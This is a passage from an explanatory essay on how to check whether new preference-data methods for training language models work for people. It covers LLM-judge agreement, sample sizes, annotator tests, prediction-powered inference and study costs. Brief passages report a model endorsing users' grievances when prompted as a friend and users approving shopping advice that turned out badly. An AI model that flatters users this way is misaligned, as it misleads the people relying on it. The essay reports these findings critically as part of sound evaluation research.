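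The answer key can also measure the wrong thing. The customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used awards a point only if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned no point as successful, and 33% of those that earned a point as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what users care about. They are probably right, but RLHS gives a reason not to always trust users' judgments, since its customers were satisfied with purchases that turned out badly.

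For some claims, ordinary users are poor judges of the outcome. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who described personal problems on Reddit. The model agreed with the writer's view of who was to blame more often when prompted to reply as a close friend, and less often when prompted to reply as a therapist. Lay raters found both styles about equally helpful. By majority vote, they detected only 60% of the cases of such agreement that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

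Two language-model judges agreed substantially with the trained raters. A model judge checked against experts may therefore be better than a crowd of ordinary users at evaluating whether a method makes an assistant endorse users' grievances. The crowd's ratings are still the relevant evidence for a claim that users will like the assistant more, even when they like it for a bad reason.

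## How much human checking does a claim need?

A claim that people will prefer the result of a new method usually needs several hundred direct human comparisons, in addition to any human labels used for training. Many studies instead compare a few dozen of the simulated annotator's labels with human ones, which is much cheaper but doesn't test the claim. Researchers can also combine human and model labels statistically, though for preferences this rarely reduces the number of human labels needed by more than about a third.

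### What can a small agreement check show?

*PanicToCalm* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to counsel people during panic attacks. GPT-4o played the client, rated candidate replies for empathy and directiveness, and supplied the preferences for 19,103 training pairs. As a check, three experts each picked the better response in 50 pairs, and the majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of them.

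With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for that rate is about 76% to 94%, so GPT-4o's error rate could be from 6% to 24%. The reply pairs were also easier to judge than most, because each pair compared GPT-4o's highest-rated candidate with its lowest-rated one.

Even a perfect estimate of the agreement rate would not show whether training on the labels made the counsellor better. Lee and colleagues had people compare the finished model with three others, which is useful evidence about the model as a whole. But those models differed from it in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the simulated labels. To isolate it, people would need to compare the finished model with the same model before preference training.

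A high agreement rate also leaves room for a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement rate *a* can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − *a* in either direction. At 88% agreement, a judge could give a model with a true win rate of 50% any score from 38% to 62%. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true win rates were more than 20 points apart.

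Agreement on one dataset is also a poor guide to agreement on another. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open judges and found that, after correction for position bias, they matched human labels on average for 82% of pairs in an easy part of RewardBench, 70% in MT-Bench and 62% in a set of arena votes. Agreement can vary as much within a task. Kim (2026, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*) cites a study of empathic communication in which the kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

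A larger agreement check would be more precise, but it would require many human labels. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues study how many are needed to measure a judge's performance in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. Estimating an agreement rate of 80% to within 3 points takes about 680 labels by the ordinary formula for a proportion, nearly as many as a researcher would need to test a modest preference claim directly.

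### How many comparisons does a preference claim need?

Suppose people compare the responses of a model trained with a new method to those of a model trained with the baseline. If the two are equally good, the expected win rate is 50%. To detect a true win rate of p, the study needs about this many comparisons:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

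| True win rate | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

A study with 50 comparisons can reliably detect only a win rate of about 69% or more. Few new filters or selection rules are likely to beat a sensible baseline that often.

Comparing the two models directly is much more efficient than comparing each with a third model, as AlpacaFarm did. To tell a win rate of 55% from one of 50% against the same reference, a study needs about 1,560 comparisons for each model, or four times as many in total. (Using the same prompts for both would reduce this somewhat.)

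The 780 comparisons should also use 780 different prompts. If three people judge each of 260 prompts and their choices have a correlation of 0.3, the 780 votes estimate the win rate about as precisely as 490 independent votes would. Collecting several votes per prompt is useful for measuring disagreement, but collecting one vote on each of many prompts gives a better estimate of the win rate.

These figures apply to one pair of trained models, but a claim about a method should still hold when someone trains the models again. Suppose the true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If researchers split the 780 comparisons across three runs of each method, the chance of detecting an average win rate of 55% falls from 80% to about 50%. Collecting more votes on the same models can't remove this variation, so researchers need to plan for several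 training runs.

To claim that a method saves labels, a researcher has to show that the model trained on fewer labels isn't worse by more than an acceptable amount, chosen in advance. If the models are equally good, ruling out a win rate below 45% takes about 780 comparisons. Finding "no significant difference" in a small study isn't enough, because the study could easily miss a real loss.

### The alternative annotator test

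Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a more rigorous way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have labelled. For preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each pair, calculate how many of the other annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
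2. Find the share of pairs on which the model matches the others at least as well as that person does. Then find the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the model's share is lower than the person's by ε or more. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
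4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose the model matches the others better than a crowd-worker does on 22 of 100 pairs, worse on 14, and equally well on 64. The model then does at least as well as the worker on 86% of pairs, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 78%. With the 10-point allowance added, the model's 8-point lead becomes 18 points, or 3.0 standard errors, so the model clearly beats this worker. Without the allowance, its lead is only 1.3 standard errors, which is inconclusive.

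Of the ten datasets in the study, MT-Bench is closest to ordinary preference data, because experts compared two conversations with different models. None of the six models passed the test on this dataset. GPT-4o did best, matching the experts' majority 68% of the time. More elaborate prompts didn't get any model over the threshold on average. These are old models, but the result shows that a model can have respectable accuracy and still fail the test.

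*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for data in which different people label different items, as in most crowdsourcing. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how this changes agreement among the three. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items were often sufficient.

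Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. One dataset had correct answers to compare with the test's results. On that dataset, eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means less when people hardly agree. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is zero at chance. On a dataset of video preferences, human alpha was only 0.04. The test's allowance is ten per cent of the remaining disagreement, here 0.096, so a model could eliminate all agreement and stay within it. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences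 between generated outputs did not reach that.

Neither test can establish that a preference-data method works. Both measure how well a model labels a fixed set of items, but a new method may change the responses the model has to label. They also can't detect errors that a simulated annotator shares with the evaluator, and neither can an agreement rate.

The standard tests also favour labels that are more consistent than human ones. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with a fixed set of labels, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. In AlpacaFarm, however, the more consistent annotator gave a more misleading comparison of methods. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version for studies of disagreement, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowed amount. This version suits simulated annotators better, but a model can still match the amount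 of human disagreement without matching its pattern.

### How can a few human labels correct many model labels?

Kim points out that researchers usually discard their human ratings once the judge passes an agreement check. It would be better to keep those ratings in the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by measuring the judge's bias on a small human-labelled sample and subtracting it from the judge-based estimate.

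Let N be the number of prompts with only the judge's verdict and n the number with both a human verdict and the judge's. Each verdict is 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses. The estimated human win rate is

(average judge verdict on the N prompts) + (average of human minus judge verdict on the n prompts)

Suppose the judge prefers the new model on 60% of 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, chosen at random from the same source, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 54%. The judge's win rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 53%.

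This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, even if the judge shares every error of the simulated annotator that supplied the training labels. The human sample measures the judge's bias on these two models, so the correction covers any judge errors that the new method taught its model to exploit. A correction measured on an earlier pair of models could miss those errors.

The judge's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. Its variance is

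Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

With unlimited judge verdicts, the first term disappears. If wins and losses are balanced, a human verdict has a variance of 0.25. When the judge agrees with people on 80% of prompts, the difference between their verdicts is zero on those prompts and plus or minus one on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.20. The correction therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by 20%. But at 65% agreement the variance is 0.35, so the researcher would do better to ignore the judge and average the human verdicts.

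A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

(average human verdict on the n prompts) + λ × (average judge verdict on the N prompts − average judge verdict on the n prompts)

In the balanced case with unlimited judge verdicts, the best weight equals the correlation ρ between human and judge verdicts, and the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone. Here ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, so at 80% agreement it is 0.6 and the same precision takes 36% fewer human labels, while at 65% agreement it is 0.3 and the reduction is only 9%.

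| Agreement with a human rater | Correlation | Human comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 780 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 710 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 590 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 280 |

AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, and a single human rater did only slightly better. Savings near 9% are therefore more realistic for that kind of data than savings near 36%. Responses from a new method and its baseline may also be closer in quality than typical pairs, which would lower agreement further.

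The number of judge verdicts is finite in practice, but this makes little difference. Kim gives a formula for the number of human labels required. If a purely human study would need n* labels, then

N / n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π) / π

where N is now the total number of prompts judged by the model and π is the share that people also judge. With 80% agreement and 8,000 prompts, a study that would have needed 780 human comparisons needs about 520. No number of judge verdicts can bring this below 500.

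Kim's own example is more optimistic. It assumes ρ² is 0.7, so that 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings can replace 200 human ones. For balanced preference labels, the judge would have to agree with a human rater about 92% of the time to reach that correlation.

A judge may be useful for some prompts and useless for others. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, where it agrees with people 80% of the time, and half are creative writing, where it agrees 50% of the time. Its overall agreement is 65%, which saves 9% of the human labels. If the researcher uses its verdicts only on the factual questions, the saving doubles to 18%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) presents a method that uses the data to find where predictions are useful. It also notes that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

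More elaborate sampling requires more careful statistics. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. A researcher who chooses new pairs based on the votes so far needs a version designed for that. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) sensibly recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores, and adding further corrections only if their benefit justifies the extra work.

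### Why does a judge save so little when models are strong?

Dorner and colleagues found that when the true score is binary, such as right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can save at most half of the human labels. This limit holds for any correction method, however many judge verdicts the researcher collects.

Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. The judge is most useful when its ten mistakes are all on questions the model got right. It then catches all ten of the model's errors but also marks ten correct answers wrong. Only half of the answers it marks wrong are actually wrong, and ρ² is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the labels. As both become more accurate, the best possible saving approaches 50%.

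Shared errors make the judge less useful. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the model on five questions, it marks those answers correct. It then catches only five of the model's ten errors and still raises five false alarms, so the saving in human checking drops to about 20%.

In a balanced comparison of two models, the judge would have to agree with a human rater more than 85% of the time to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench suggest that such reductions are rare, since they occurred only in the easier case where leading models judged much weaker ones.

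### A study design for a new method

The following design would test whether a new way to collect or filter preference data works for people:

1. **Develop the method in simulation.** Researchers can try as many variants as they like, preferably with several simulated annotators that make different kinds of errors.
2. **Freeze the choices.** Before collecting the main human data, they write down the final method, its settings, the baseline, the number of labels and the rules for excluding raters. If a setting depends on how noisy the labels are, they tune it on a small separate set of human labels.
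3. **Train the best method and the baseline on human labels.** Both should have the same label budget, unless the claim is that the new method needs fewer labels.
4. **Have people judge both models.** Raters who didn't label the training data compare responses to new prompts, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which.
5. **Run the simulated evaluator on the same responses.** This measures its bias, and the researchers can use its verdicts to sharpen the human estimate.

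The baseline for a filter should discard the same number of pairs at random, so that the comparison tests the filter's choice of pairs. The baseline for a selection rule should be random selection with fresh labels from the same pool of raters. If there is money to test a third method, it should be one that did badly in simulation. Otherwise, the study can't show whether simulation wrongly rejects good methods.

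The design combines AlpacaFarm's human pipeline with the independent scoring of DxHF and RLHS. It compares only one method with a baseline, so it costs far less than repeating every simulated experiment with people.

It makes sense to have people check prompts slightly more often when the simulated annotators disagree. In the cheapest design, the sampling rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ²). Suppose the judge matches people 80% of the time when the simulators agree and 50% of the time when they don't. The best sampling rates for agreed and disputed prompts are then in a ratio of 0.8 to 1, so people should check disputed prompts 25% more often.

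Kim gives an example with a larger gap, where the judge predicts human ratings well for half the items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly for the rest (ρ² = 0.3). The most efficient design uses 94 human ratings, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. A design that samples the first half much more heavily needs 195 for the same precision. But well-chosen unequal rates usually save little compared with sampling all items at the same rate. The saving was at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, and barely 2% when the values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3.

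Whatever the sampling rates, each human verdict must be weighted in inverse proportion to its prompt's chance of selection. If people check 20% of the disputed prompts and 16% of the others, a verdict on an undisputed prompt counts 1.25 times as much as a verdict on a disputed one. Without this weighting, the disputed prompts would have too much influence on the estimated win rate.

People also need to judge some prompts on which every simulator agrees. *Who determines what is relevant?* (2024) describes ways for people and models to share relevance judgements, including one in which people decide only when models disagree. That might be an efficient way to label data, but a check for circularity that worked this way would miss errors that all the simulators share, because those errors produce unanimous verdicts.

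The human verdicts must also be independent of the models. *Who determines what is relevant?* notes that people tend to rely too much on machine suggestions and that many crowd-workers already use language models in their work. Raters therefore shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own, and the researchers should find out whether raters used a model to choose.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a few repeated and reworded items, which can show how stable the human judgments are. These items wouldn't reveal a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else. Detecting that requires several items on each quality and a record of who rated what.

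### What would such a study cost?

Suppose a team is testing a filter and pays $1 per human label. The filter and the baseline can start from the same 5,000 labelled pairs, since each only discards some of them.

| Human labels | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, shared by both methods | 5,000 | $5,000 |
| Direct comparisons of the two models | 780 | $780 |
| Repeated comparisons to measure consistency | 80 | $80 |
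| **Total** | **5,860** | **$5,860** |

Testing a selection rule requires a second set of training labels, because the rule and the baseline choose different pairs. This raises the total to $10,860. If the claim is that the rule needs only half as many labels as the baseline, the second set has 2,500 pairs and the total is $8,360.

Most of the money goes to training labels, so a cheaper evaluation hardly changes the total. With a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, prediction-powered inference would reduce the 780 human comparisons to about 520. That would save $260, minus up to $80 for 8,000 judge verdicts. With experts who charge $50 per comparison, it would save about $13,000, which easily justifies the extra statistical work.

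A team that can't afford human training labels could still spend $780 on the human comparison, using models trained with simulated labels. The team would learn whether people prefer the new model, but not whether the method would work with human labels.

### What if human studies are too slow, or people can't judge?

The strongest practical objection to human studies is that they can't keep up with new models. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared models with experts on executive decisions, describes human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended tasks. But it also reports that another group of experts would give somewhat different scores, and that adding newer models means repeating the study with experts who may no longer be available.

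This is a serious problem for a leaderboard, which has to rank every new model. It matters less for a claim about a method, which needs one well-planned comparison after the simulated work is finished. Researchers can keep the responses and human verdicts so that others can test new judges on them, but they can't use those verdicts to correct a judge's scores for a new model, since the judge's bias may be different for that model.

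Hiring more raters doesn't help when they can't judge the answers correctly, as with the bad shopping advice in RLHS. More votes would only measure their mistaken opinion more precisely. The alternatives are experts, verifiable outcomes and existing human datasets.

Experts are the natural choice for judging claims about medical, legal or scientific quality. Prediction-powered inference can lower the cost of using them, because the cheap verdicts can come from crowd-workers as well as from a model. Dorner and colleagues' results apply equally to both. If lay raters agree with experts 80% of the time, 2,000 lay comparisons reduce the number of expert comparisons from 780 to about 580. At $1 per lay comparison and $50 per expert comparison, the total falls from $39,000 to $31,000. A model judge with the same agreement would save more, so it is worth testing both on a small expert sample.

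Expert labels can also be unreliable. The three experts in *PanicToCalm* agreed only moderately, scoring 0.415 on a measure closely related to Gwet's AC1. One version of Calderon and colleagues' test compares how well the model and a group of non-experts match a single expert. They warn that weak non-experts can make the model look good, so a paper should report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

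Verifiable outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, need no raters and are easy to recheck for each new model. But many methods for preference data exist because no such check is available.

Existing human datasets are the cheapest to use, and they suit claims about the labels themselves, as in DxHF's simulation. If a dataset has several people's labels for each pair, a researcher could give one person's label to a filter and use the other labels to check what the filter removed. This would test the filter on real human errors instead of random flips.

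Old labels can't show whether people prefer a newly trained model, because nobody has judged its responses. They also limit tests of selection rules, which can choose only among pairs that someone has already labelled. Calderon and colleagues add that models may have been trained on popular public datasets, which would make their agreement with people higher than it would be on new data. A recent or private dataset is therefore a better test of a simulated annotator, even if it is smaller.
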